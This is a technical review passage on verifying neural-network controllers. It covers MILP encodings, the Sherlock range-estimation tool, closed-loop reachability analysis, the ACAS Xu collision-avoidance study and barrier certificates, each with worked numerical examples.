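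Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how using separate limits l and u affects verification time on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average with separate limits, and 4,598 seconds with the limits −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. One likely reason is that a unit whose input lies in [3, 5] is always on, but this can't be inferred from the symmetric limits [−5, 5]. Their verifier was also two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, and it handled a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

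That last figure doesn't carry over directly to controllers. Tjeng and colleagues tested tiny changes to a given image, and most units can't switch between on and off within such a small region. In the network from the 3.5-second test, only about 121 of 4,804 units could switch. A second network with the same architecture but different training had about 546 such units and took 136 seconds per image. An operating region that covers everything a controller might encounter will usually leave many more units able to switch.

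Even exact limits don't always give the tightest possible relaxation. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) considers the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow 0.25. The paper offers stronger formulations, but big-M remains in use. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that big-M needs just one binary variable and a few inequalities per neuron, and *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) still describes it as popular because it is simple.

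To bound a whole controller, one writes these constraints for every unit, adds the inequalities Ax ≤ d that define the operating region, and uses a solver to maximise the output. The relaxation gives a first upper bound. If some t is fractional, the solver either splits the problem into t = 0 and t = 1 or adds an inequality that rules out the fraction without removing any true solution. It discards a subproblem if its relaxed maximum is no greater than an output already found. In exact arithmetic, this plain MILP approach returns the true maximum, with no slack.

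### Sherlock: climbing first, then asking for δ more

A MILP solver discards subproblems by comparing them with the best output found so far, so finding a high output early saves work. Dutta and colleagues noticed that following the network's gradient can find one with little computation, since the network's function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. This search may stop at a local maximum that isn't the highest output, so their tool, Sherlock, alternates between gradient search and MILP queries.

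Sherlock performs range estimation, which means finding an interval with slack δ that contains the network's outputs over a closed and bounded region P. It finds the upper end of the interval as follows.

1. Pick a state x in P and compute F(x).
2. Compute the gradient of F at x. Then solve a linear program that moves as far as possible in that direction while staying in P and in the polyhedron of inputs that activate the same units as x. Repeat from the new state until the output stops rising, and call the output there û.
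3. Ask the MILP solver whether any state in P has an output of at least û + δ. If it finds one, return to step 2 from that state.
4. If there is none, report u = û + δ.

The linear program can take a long step because F is exactly linear within the polyhedron. Its solution usually lies on the boundary, so Sherlock perturbs it slightly at random to move into a neighbouring piece with a different gradient. In step 3, the MILP solver can stop at the first state that reaches the threshold instead of finding the best one. For the lower end of the range, Sherlock descends and then searches for an output at least δ lower.

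Dutta and colleagues proved that this procedure always stops, and that its answer is within δ of the true maximum u* of F over P. This maximum exists because F is continuous and P is closed and bounded. Let u₀ be the output at the starting state. Climbing never lowers the output, and every successful query raises it by at least δ, so after m successful queries the output is at least u₀ + mδ. It can't exceed u*, so m is at most (u* − u₀)/δ, and the procedure must stop.

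Dutta and colleagues state the limit as ⌈(u* − u₀)/δ⌉ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. This limit includes the final, unsuccessful query unless (u* − u₀)/δ is a whole number, when there may be one more round. For example, the formula gives 0 rounds for a search that starts at the maximum, but the search still needs one query to prove that it is there.

For accuracy, consider the last round. The MILP solver has established that no state in P has an output of u or more, so u* ≤ u. The value û is the output at an actual state, so û ≤ u*. Since u = û + δ, it follows that

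u* ≤ u ≤ u* + δ.

The bound is valid as long as the climbing step never lowers the output. A poor climbing step slows the search but does not invalidate the bound.

### The search on the two-unit network

With δ = 0.01, suppose the upper search starts at x = −0.5, where F(x) = 0.5. ReLU(x+1) is on and ReLU(x) is off, so the gradient is 1, and the polyhedron for this pattern is the interval [−1, 0]. The linear program moves to the right-hand end, x = 0, where the output is 1. Beyond that point both units are on and the gradient is 0, so climbing stops with û = 1.

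The query is then whether any x in [−1, 1] has F(x) ≥ 1.01. With M = 2 for both units, the relaxation allows outputs up to 1.5, so the solver has to split. If it splits on the state of ReLU(x+1), the "on" case has a relaxed maximum of 1, and the "off" case leaves only x = −1, where the output is 0. Both are below 1.01, so Sherlock reports u = 1.01. The theorem's limit here is 51 queries, since (1 − 0.5)/0.01 = 50 is a whole number, but Sherlock needed only one because it climbed first.

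The lower search shows why the MILP query is necessary. Suppose the search starts at x = 0.5, where F(x) = 1, the highest output. Both units are on throughout [0, 1] and the function is flat there, so the gradient is 0 and gives no direction to descend. A method that relied on gradients alone might report 1 as the minimum. The MILP query searches for an x with F(x) ≤ 0.99, and any x from −1 to −0.01 qualifies. Suppose the solver returns x = −0.3, where the output is 0.7 and the gradient is 1. The linear program then moves left to x = −1, where the output is 0. A second query searches for an x with F(x) ≤ −0.01. None exists, so Sherlock reports l = −0.01.

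Three MILP queries gave the output invariant −0.01 ≤ F(x) ≤ 1.01 for all x in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gave the wider range [−1, 2].

### What the experiments found

In the 2017 experiments, Dutta and colleagues set δ = 0.001 and used Gurobi for the MILP queries. They compared Sherlock with Reluplex, which handles only yes-or-no queries, so they got a range by querying it on ever smaller intervals until the answer was within 0.01. They generated 100 random networks for each of several sizes, with inputs between −1 and 1 and a limit of 20 minutes per network. The table shows selected results, with each tool's average time on the networks it solved.

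| Inputs | Hidden layers × units | Share of non-zero weights | Solved by Sherlock | Solved by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10 | 50% | 100 (0.47 s) | 66 (2.5 s) |
| 4 | 5 × 10 | 50% | 100 (4.6 s) | 53 (207.5 s) |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 50% | 64 (40 s) | 12 (621.6 s) |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 95% | 40 (51 s) | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 5% | 99 (6.7 s) | 32 (70.3 s) |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 20% | 8 (354.8 s) | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

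Sherlock solved more networks than Reluplex in every group where either tool solved any, even though its tolerance was ten times finer. But many of Reluplex's failures came from an internal error in the prototype, so the counts partly reflect the quality of the software. Connection density mattered as much as the number of units. For networks with 250 units, the number Sherlock solved fell from 99 to zero as the share of non-zero weights rose from 5% to 50%.

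Trained networks were easier to analyze than random ones. On six networks trained on known functions of two inputs, Sherlock took 1.9 seconds to find the output range of the smallest, which had 100 units, and just under 10 minutes for the largest, which had 1,500. Reluplex took about 2 minutes and 14 minutes on the two smallest, and more than an hour on each of the other four.

The example closest to this report's subject was a controller for a plant with three state variables, governed by ṗ = r³ − q, q̇ = r and ṙ = c, where c is the command. Dutta and colleagues designed a model predictive controller, which chooses each command by optimising over predicted future states, to bring the plant to rest at the origin. They trained a network with hidden layers of 300 and 200 units to copy it. For all states in the box [−0.5, 0.5]³, Sherlock proved that the network's command lies in [−2.68772, 3.00263].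 Since δ was 0.001, the true maximum lies between 3.00163 and 3.00263. An engineer could use these limits to choose a motor, but they don't show that the controller brings the plant to rest.

These results didn't show whether the climbing was better than giving the whole problem to Gurobi. Dutta, Jha and colleagues tested this in 2018 on 16 networks, with δ = 0.05, and Dutta and colleagues published the comparison again in their 2019 paper on Sherlock. Several of the networks were a plant model and a controller chained together over multiple steps, an early use of Sherlock for reachability analysis. Reluplex had an easier task than the others because it only had to confirm the range that Sherlock had found. The table shows single-core CPU times for the eight networks that show the pattern most clearly.

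| Layers | Units | Sherlock | Plain MILP | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 778 | 12.5 s | 4.3 s | did not complete |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 min 20 s | 36 s | 1 h 6 min |
| 9 | 1,527 | 56 s | 2 min 11 s | did not complete |
| 14 | 2,292 | 8 min 11 s | 1 h 1 min | did not complete |
| 26 | 2,340 | 17 min 12 s | 18 min 58 s | did not complete |
| 19 | 3,057 | 1 h 7 min | 15 h 1 min | did not complete |
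| 24 | 3,822 | 5 h 57 min | timed out | did not complete |
| 127 | 6,845 | 3 min 27 s | timed out | did not complete |

The plain MILP was faster on most of the small networks, where there was little search to save. Dutta, Jha and colleagues explain that climbing saves time when N₁T > N₂T + KS, where N₁ is the number of subproblems the plain solver explores, N₂ the number Sherlock's queries explore, T the time per subproblem, K the number of climbs and S the time per climb. Climbing saved time on the six largest networks. With 23 cores, however, the plain solver also finished the network with 3,822 units, in about 112 hours of CPU time compared with 73 for Sherlock.

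The largest of these six networks was one of the quickest to solve. Sherlock's first climb happened to reach the maximum, and the relaxation was tight enough to prove this without any splitting. Difficulty therefore depends on how much splitting remains after a good climb, which the number of units predicts poorly.

Some of Sherlock's speedup may come from the slack rather than from climbing, because Sherlock could stop within 0.05 of the maximum, and Dutta, Jha and colleagues don't give a similar tolerance for the plain solver. All of these times are out of date, since they describe prototypes and solver versions from 2017 and 2018.

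### Choosing δ

The maximum number of rounds is proportional to 1/δ, so increasing δ from 0.001 to 0.05 cuts it by a factor of 50. This matters less in practice, because most of the progress toward the maximum comes from climbing. In the random-network experiments, δ = 0.001 allowed a thousand rounds per unit of output. The average was at most 24 rounds in any group, although one network needed 407.

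A larger slack also makes each query easier to refute. With M = 2, the relaxation of the two-unit network allows outputs up to 1.5. At δ = 0.6, the final query is whether the output can reach 1.6, which the relaxation rules out at once. At δ = 0.01, the threshold is 1.01, which the relaxation allows, so the solver has to split the query into subproblems. On a network with hundreds of undecided units, the smaller slack can add many thousands of subproblems.

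The slack makes the contract looser. The engineer has to allow for commands up to δ beyond anything the controller produces, and the argument about the plant may then fail. For the plant whose next state is 0.5x + 0.4c, any δ up to 0.25 was small enough. Working backwards from the plant like this is a better way to choose δ than picking the smallest value the solver can manage. Because δ is in the same units as the command, it also needs to suit the scale of the output. A slack of 0.001 is tiny for the three-input controller, whose commands span about 5.7, but would be too large to be useful for one whose commands span 0.002.

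Slack is a particular problem when the required limit equals an endpoint of the true range. Suppose a cruise controller's command never exceeds 0 when the gap is short, and reaches 0 in some state. Sherlock will then report an upper bound above 0 however small δ is, so its interval can't prove that the controller never accelerates. The plain MILP can prove this, at least in exact arithmetic. When the requirement leaves some room, as with "the command stays below 3.1", a single query for F(x) ≥ 3.1 can check it without computing a range. Range estimation is most useful when the engineer doesn't yet know what limit the plant needs.

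In exact arithmetic, the reported bound is true for any δ, because Sherlock reports a bound only after the MILP solver has ruled out every state whose output would exceed it. Gurobi rounds its calculations, so it could in principle miss a violating state. Later work studies rounding errors in MILP solvers.

The bound is guaranteed to be tight only for networks that the encoding represents exactly. For smooth activations such as tanh, Dutta, Jha and colleagues proposed replacing the curve with several straight pieces, each with an error band wide enough to contain the curve. The resulting bound still covers every output, but the error bands can push it more than δ above the true maximum. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2019), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, also gave up some tightness, in their case to reduce the number of neurons. They build a smaller network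 whose weights are intervals and whose output range contains that of the original.

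## 2018 to 2022: carrying output bounds around the feedback loop

By 2018, tools such as Sherlock could bound a controller's output to within any chosen slack. Even a perfectly tight bound can fail to prove that the closed loop is safe, as the two-unit network F(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) shows. Let the plant's next state be

x⁺ = x + 0.5 − F(x),

and suppose the loop must stay in [−1, 1]. For x between −1 and 0, the command is x + 1, so the next state is exactly −0.5. For x between 0 and 1, the command is 1 and the next state is x − 0.5. Every next state therefore lies in [−0.5, 0.5], well inside the region.

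Knowing only that the command lies in [0, 1] isn't enough to reach this conclusion. That bound allows a command of 1 at x = −1, which would give a next state of −1.5, and a command of 0 at x = 1, which would give 1.5. The network actually returns 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, but the range computed from the bound alone is still [−1.5, 1.5], so the proof fails. Tightening the bound isn't possible, because [0, 1] is already the network's exact output range. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, call this way of computing next states excessively conservative, since a controller would hardly ever apply both extreme commands at the same state.

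### Dividing the region into cells

One remedy is to divide [−1, 1] into small cells of width h, with a boundary at 0, where the network's slope changes, and compute an output range for the command on each cell, with slack δ. The worst results come from pairing one end of a cell with the command from the other end.

Take a cell [a, a + h] to the left of 0. The true commands run from a + 1 to a + h + 1, so the reported range is at worst [a + 1 − δ, a + h + 1 + δ]. The lowest next state pairs the smallest state with the largest command:

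a + 0.5 − (a + h + 1 + δ) = −0.5 − h − δ.

The highest next state is (a + h) + 0.5 − (a + 1 − δ) = −0.5 + h + δ. On cells to the right of 0, the true command is always 1 and the reported range is at worst [1 − δ, 1 + δ]. Together, these cells give next states between −0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ.

The tightest requirement comes from the left-hand cells, where −0.5 − h − δ must be at least −1. The loop therefore provably stays in [−1, 1] when

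h + δ ≤ 0.5.

The other limits then also hold, so the region is forward invariant. If the solver uses all its slack, a larger h + δ makes the proof fail.

| Cell width h | Number of cells | Largest slack δ that still gives a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 16 | 0.375 |

Using more cells allows more slack in the solver's bounds. Four cells are enough only if the solver is exact, while eight allow a slack of 0.25, a quarter of the command's whole range. Going from eight to sixteen doubles the number of range computations for a modest gain. Cell width and slack trade one for one here because the plant adds the state and subtracts the command with equal weight. If the plant multiplied the command by 10, the slack would count ten times as much.

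The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each of the six axes in the cruise control benchmark into eight cells would require 262,144 separate range computations. Later tools avoid much of this splitting by computing linear bounds on the command that vary with the state.

For a plant this simple, we can also avoid cells altogether by using a MILP solver to maximize x + 0.5 − F(x) instead of F(x). The solver then considers each state together with its own command and finds the true limits, −0.5 and 0.5, so any δ up to 0.5 is enough.

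### Reachable sets and template polyhedra

Many safety questions concern a limited time, such as the five seconds after the car ahead brakes. The reachable sets begin with R₀, the set of starting states, and Rₜ₊₁ contains the next state of every state in Rₜ. A loop is safe for N steps if none of R₀, …, R_N contains an unsafe state. Everett and colleagues also define a version in which R_N must lie entirely inside a target set. Over-approximations of these sets are enough to prove either property, but neither property covers what happens after step N. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), which develops proofs without a time horizon, describes closed-loop reachability as useful for bounded-time safety.

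The exact reachable set of a loop with a ReLU network can be a union of polyhedra whose number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Dutta, Jha and colleagues, in *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018), kept one polyhedron per step and fixed the directions of its faces in advance. A template sets these directions with a list of linear expressions e₁, …, eᵣ in the state variables. A template polyhedron bounds each expression below and above, lⱼ ≤ eⱼ ≤ uⱼ. With two state variables x and y, the template {x, y} produces boxes, and adding x + y and x − y produces octagons.

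To advance one step, the tool minimises and maximises each of the r expressions over all the next states that the current polyhedron allows. That takes 2r optimisation problems, each containing both the network and the plant, as in the query about x + 0.5 − F(x). Dutta and colleagues adapted Sherlock to solve them, so each limit is within δ of the tightest possible limit for that step.

Sherlock accepts only linear constraints and ReLU networks, so the plant had to be modeled as a network too. Dutta and colleagues trained a network for each system on data simulated from its differential equations. Their proofs therefore apply to the learned plant, and extending them to the original equations would require a proved bound on the difference between the two.

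They trained controllers for seven systems with two to four state variables and aimed to show that every run reaches a target set around the origin. At each step, the algorithm drops the states that have reached the target and continues with the others. It succeeds when none remain. Computing the reachable sets took between 7.5 seconds and 63 minutes on a 24-core server.

### How the excess accumulates

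Each computed set is the starting point for the next, so any excess in one step carries over. In the loop x⁺ = x + 0.5 − F(x), for example, the true reachable set shrinks from [−1, 1] to the single point −0.5 in three steps. The last column gives the sets that one-step queries return if each uses its full slack, for any δ up to 1/6.

| Step | True reachable set | Computed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5 − δ, 0.5 + δ] |
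| 2 | [−0.5, 0] | [−0.5 − δ, 2δ] |
| 3 | −0.5 only | [−0.5 − δ, −0.5 + 3δ] |
| 4 | −0.5 only | [−0.5 − δ, −0.5 + δ] |

The error at the upper end grows by δ per step until step 4, when the whole computed set lies left of 0. Every state in that set leads to exactly −0.5, which removes the earlier error.

Dutta and colleagues state that the limits at step i are off by at most iδ. The example fits this, but the claim holds only under two conditions that they don't list. The first is that a step of the loop never moves two states farther apart. If each step doubles the state, it also doubles the existing error and adds δ, so after ten steps the error can be 1,023δ instead of 10δ.

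The other condition is that the template can describe each set exactly. Consider a plant that rotates its two-variable state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, starting in the square with both variables between −1 and 1. After one step the true set is the same square, tilted by 45 degrees, and the smallest box around it is √2 times as wide as the original. Rotating that box and enclosing it again gives a box twice as wide as the original. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it occurs even when δ = 0. An octagon template avoids it here because it also bounds x + y and x − y, which describe the tilted square exactly, but few plants match a small template this well.

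A k-step query reduces both kinds of error. It puts k copies of the controller and plant into one optimisation problem and bounds only the state after the last copy. It encloses no intermediate sets, and the slack enters only once. On the two-unit loop, a three-step query from [−1, 1] gives −0.5 ± δ directly. On the turning plant, an eight-step query returns the original square. However, the problem has k times as many on-off variables, and the solver's work can grow exponentially with their number. Dutta and colleagues used up to five steps per query when computing reachable sets, and the system with five steps was the one that took 63 minutes.

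The choice between these methods remains in later papers, which call the one-step method "concrete" and the multi-step method "symbolic". *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) describes the concrete method as fast but overly conservative, and the symbolic method as much tighter but slow over long horizons. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) names scalability as the main difficulty with multi-step analysis. A common compromise is to compute several one-step sets and then tighten the result with a multi-step computation, as *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) does. *TTT* (2024) automates the refinement over time steps, and computes some reachable sets 20 to 70% faster than hand-tuned approaches with the same error.

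### A polynomial with a proved error

Differential equations describe most plants, but a MILP can't encode them exactly. Established tools such as Flow* compute reachable sets for these equations, so a simple approach is to bound the command with Sherlock and pass the interval to Flow*. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, tried this on the Tora benchmark, in which a motor swings a rotating mass to steady an oscillating platform. The controller had 300 neurons, and the starting box was only 0.01 wide in each of four variables. The overestimate of the reachable set grew uncontrollably after two control steps.

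Their alternative gives Flow* a formula for the command in terms of the state. Over the current set of states D, they find a polynomial p and an interval I such that

F(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D.

Flow* already represents sets of states as Taylor models, which have this same form of a polynomial plus an error interval. The whole computation therefore keeps track of how the command depends on the state. At each control step, the method works as follows.

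1. Compute a Taylor model that contains every state the plant can be in when the controller reads it.
2. Run the network on sample states from this set and fit a polynomial p to the outputs by regression.
3. Prove an interval I that contains F(x) − p(x) for every state in the set.
4. Pass p + I to Flow* as the command, and compute the plant's motion until the next control step.

The samples affect how well p fits, but the guarantee depends only on the third step. This step is hard because F(x) − p(x) combines ReLUs with a polynomial, and solvers for such mixed problems fail on even tiny networks. Dutta and colleagues therefore replace p with linear pieces on small boxes, using interval analysis to check that each piece stays within a tolerance of p. A MILP solver, helped by Sherlock's local search, then bounds the difference between the network and the linear pieces. Adding the two error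 bounds gives I.

In the two-unit loop, a formula can bound the command more tightly than an interval. On [−1, 1], F(x) − 0.5x lies between 0.5 and 1, so the command is 0.5x + 0.75 with an error of at most 0.25. The next state is then 0.5x − 0.25 ± 0.25. A quadratic formula lowers the error bound to 0.0625.

| Description of the command on [−1, 1] | Range for the next state |
|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
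| 0.5x + 0.75 ± 0.25 | [−1, 0.5] |
| −0.5x² + 0.5x + 0.9375 ± 0.0625 | [−0.625, 0.625] |
| Exact network | [−0.5, 0.5] |

Without any cells, the linear formula barely proves that the loop stays in [−1, 1]. The quadratic one proves it with a margin of 0.375, so the error bound can be somewhat loose.

On Tora, the polynomial method completed all 20 control steps, and it also handled a starting box 0.1 wide in 37 seconds. Across ten systems with two to four state variables, it computed reachable sets for 20 to 100 control steps in 6.5 seconds to 18 minutes, while the direct combination of Flow* and Sherlock worked on none of them. Dutta and colleagues also applied the method to a quadrotor model with 17 state variables, starting from a box at most 0.01 wide.

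The boxes are small because, over a large set, a low-degree polynomial fits the network poorly and a high-degree one takes a lot of computation. The method can also fail to contain the error when neighbouring trajectories spread apart before they converge. Dutta and colleagues suggest splitting the state space in such cases, which brings back the computation needed to handle many cells.

### Other representations of the network

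Tools from the same period differ mainly in how they represent the network for the reachability computation. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) turns it into differential equations. As t runs from 0 to 1, y = σ(tz) follows the equation dy/dt = z·y(1 − y) and ends at σ(z), the output of a logistic unit with input z. A solver for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with switches between modes, can therefore compute the network's layers along with the plant's motion. The translation is exact, but it works only for smooth units such as the logistic function and tanh. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) uses a polynomial with an error interval, as Dutta and colleagues do, but builds the polynomial from the network's outputs on a regular grid and bounds the error using a limit on how steeply the output can change. This method covers any mixture of the usual activation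 functions but takes longer to compute. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) represents the network's behaviour with star sets, which describe states and commands as linear functions of shared variables under linear constraints. For the two-unit network, one star has state α and command α + 1 with α in [−1, 0], and the other has state α and command 1 with α in [0, 1]. Substituting these into x + 0.5 − c, where c is the command, gives the exact next states. For ReLU networks with linear plants, NNV can be exact throughout, but the number of stars grows quickly as units split them. NNV's latest version still uses star sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

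Tran and colleagues used NNV on a version of the cruise control benchmark in which the car ahead brakes harder, with a command of −5. The distance must again stay safe for five seconds. They split the lead car's initial speed into six ranges between 24 and 30 metres per second. With a linear plant, NNV proved safety for the three ranges above 27, in under 10 seconds each, and found violations in the three below. They then repeated the analysis with the same network, and therefore the same output bounds, but with a continuous-time plant that included the benchmark's air-drag term. At 30 metres per second, the drag term changes the acceleration equation only as much as a shift of 0.045 in the command would, yet the controller was unsafe in all six ranges. Tran and colleagues called this surprising and attributed it to the mismatch between the new plant and the linear model used in training.

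### Networks that imitate model predictive control

Model predictive control optimises every command, which can be too slow for small hardware. A network can learn to imitate such a controller, but the original's guarantees don't carry over automatically. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, showed how to prove three of these guarantees with the big-M encoding that Dutta and colleagues had used for output ranges. Their plants are linear, so the MILP can represent them exactly.

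The solver checks the command limits by maximising the command over the region. It checks that the state never leaves the region by maximising each face's expression over all states reachable from the region in one step. If every maximum is within its face's limit, the region is forward invariant. Proving convergence requires a k-step query to show that after k steps every state has entered a small set around the target where the network is known to be stable.

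That last part depends on the network's behaviour close to the target. Since the network is piecewise linear, it is a single linear function plus a constant there. The loop settles at the target if the constant is zero and the linear part makes the state shrink over time. Training rarely gives a constant of exactly zero, so loops with imitation networks tend to settle slightly off target. Karg and Lucia correct this by making the smallest change to the last layer's weights that makes the network equal the linear-quadratic regulator near the target. This regulator is the standard optimal controller for a linear plant without limits.

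Their case study has two state variables, each limited to [−5, 5], and a command limited to [−1, 1]. The network has one hidden layer with 10 neurons and imitates a predictive controller that looks three steps ahead. They call the plant a double integrator, meaning a position and a velocity driven by an acceleration. But with the printed matrices and no command, each step rotates the state by one radian around the origin, as in an oscillator.

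| Property | How Karg and Lucia established it |
|---|---|
| The command stays in [−1, 1] | Two extra ReLU layers clip the output, so this holds for every state |
| The state never leaves the ten-sided starting region | One-step MILPs |
| The state converges to the target | Six-step MILPs show that every state enters the stable set |

With the printed matrices and regulator, the state near the target shrinks by a factor of about 0.43 per step on average. The proofs apply to the clipped network with the change to its last layer. In simulation, the clipped network without that change followed almost the same path but didn't converge to the target.

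This result is much stronger than an output range, but it applies to a very small controller. The six-step query contains 72 ReLUs, including two at each step that clip the command, and the same query for a network with hundreds of neurons would contain thousands. The proofs also assume an exactly known linear plant with no disturbances.

### Collision avoidance in closed loop

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks became the standard test for output verification after Katz and colleagues checked them with Reluplex. Those checks covered single runs of a network, but avoiding a collision takes a long sequence of advisories, each of which changes the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022) examined the complete feedback loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

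Their assumptions favoured the system. Sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the protected aircraft keeps its own speed and follows each advisory at once. The protected aircraft turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and the controller issues a new advisory every second. The aircraft start farther apart than the networks' range of 60,760 feet, and the system fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

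Bak and Tran changed the loop to round the state to a grid before it enters each network, which avoided encoding the networks in a solver. Each network then behaves like a lookup table, so running it once gives its advisory for a whole grid cell, whatever the network's size or architecture. Their algorithm works backwards from collisions. For each small set of collision states, it computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under a given advisory, keeps the cells where the networks give that advisory, and repeats. The rounded system is unsafe if the search reaches a valid starting state, and safe if it runs out of earlier states for every collision set.

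A grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 sets of collision states to check. The search usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute. Rounding could have caused the failure, so Bak and Tran replayed the starting states on the original networks without rounding, and these also led to collisions. In one case, the intruder approached from behind and the protected aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, but the networks turned the aircraft back into it.

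Many failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for fast aircraft only. They succeeded for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, using a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

| Loop | Speed of the protected aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | Full range, 100 to 1,200 ft/s | Unsafe, with collisions replayed |
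| Original networks | 964.1 ft/s | Unsafe, with a collision replayed |
| Rounded states | 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | Proved safe at one-second checks |
| Original networks | 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | Neither proved safe nor shown unsafe |

The positive result applies only to the rounded loop, and Bak and Tran state that safety there doesn't imply safety for the original. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in under half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks would extend the method to continuous time. The collisions in the negative result occur with the original networks in the modelled dynamics, so that result doesn't depend on rounding. It concerns networks built from an early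 prototype, not the ACAS Xu system as a whole.

Random simulation would have found some of these failures but missed the most informative ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each for encounters at equal altitude, and another 100 for encounters with changing altitude. Each batch averaged about 17 collisions at equal altitude and 0.07 with changing altitude. With changing altitude, no simulated collision involved a protected aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.1 feet per second. An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that flying faster than 500 feet per second was safe.

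Rounding could also be built into the deployed controller. That controller would then actually behave like a lookup table, and the proof would apply to it, still subject to the assumptions about the aircraft and the one-second checks. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce control performance slightly, and suggest that the simpler analysis could make such a design attractive for certification.

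## 2018 to 2025: barrier certificates and solvers of limited precision

A reachable-set computation proves safety only for the steps it covers, and its error can grow from one step to the next. A barrier certificate proves safety for all time without computing reachable sets. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state, chosen so that the closed loop can never move from a state where B ≤ 0 to one where B > 0.

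Write the closed loop as dx/dt = f(x), where f combines the plant's equations with the network. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, require three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, B is falling: ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0.

The gradient ∇B lists the slope of B along each state variable, so the product in the third condition is the rate at which B changes as the loop runs. Suppose a run went from a starting state to an unsafe one. B would change continuously from at most 0 to above 0, so there would be a last moment when it equals 0 before becoming positive. B can't be falling at that moment, but the third condition requires it to be, so no such run exists. The argument works for runs of any length.

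For example, let the plant be dx/dt = 0.5 − c, where the command c comes from the two-unit network F(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x). The loop rests at x = −0.5, where the command is 0.5. Let the starting states be [−0.7, −0.3], and let every state outside [−1, 1] be unsafe. The function

B(x) = (x + 0.5)² − 0.16

is at most 0 exactly on [−0.9, −0.1], so it meets the first two conditions. It equals 0 only at −0.9 and −0.1. At −0.9 the command is 0.1, so x rises at a rate of 0.4. The slope of B there is −0.8, so B changes at a rate of −0.32. The rate at −0.1 is the same, and the loop is safe forever.

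The output range [0, 1] alone would again have been too crude, since it allows a command of 1 at x = −0.9, which would make B rise.

### What a solver of limited precision can prove

With two or more state variables, the states where B(x) = 0 usually form a curve or surface, and the third condition must hold at every point on it. The formula often contains sines from the plant and exponentials from the network, and no algorithm can decide every formula of this kind. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) showed that the problem becomes decidable if every variable has a bounded range and the algorithm works only to a solver precision η.

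To prove a property, write a violation of it as g(x) ≥ 0 and ask the solver for a state that satisfies this. As before, the solver answers "unsatisfiable" only if no such state exists, but it may answer "satisfiable" if some state satisfies the weaker formula g(x) ≥ −η. Since

g(x) ≥ 0 implies g(x) ≥ −η,

every real violation also satisfies the weaker formula, so there is always a permitted answer.

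| Largest value of g | Is the property true? | Permitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | No | "Satisfiable" only |
| From −η up to, but not including, 0 | Yes | Either |
| Below −η | Yes | "Unsatisfiable" only |

A coarse η enlarges the middle case, so it can prevent a true claim from being proved. It can't lead to a false proof, because the first case doesn't depend on η.

In the example, the solver searches for a state where B(x) = 0 and B isn't falling. It relaxes these conditions to B(x) between −η and η, and a rate of change in B of at least −η. For x between −1 and 0, this rate equals −2B(x) − 0.32, so its highest value under the relaxed conditions is 2η − 0.32. This is below −η when η is less than about 0.107, so the solver must confirm the certificate with η = 0.1 but may fail to with η = 0.2.

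The right η also depends on how the user writes the formula. Multiplying B by 10 gives an equally valid certificate, and the solver must then confirm it for any η below about 1.07. One can therefore infer little about precision from an η of 0.001 without knowing the scale of B.

Gao and colleagues prove decidability with a grid fine enough that g changes by less than η/4 between any state and a nearby grid point. They then compute g at every grid point to within η/8. The output of the two-unit network rises by at most 1 per unit of x, so with η = 0.01 a grid of 801 points is enough for [−1, 1]. The same spacing in six variables would need more than 10¹⁷ points.

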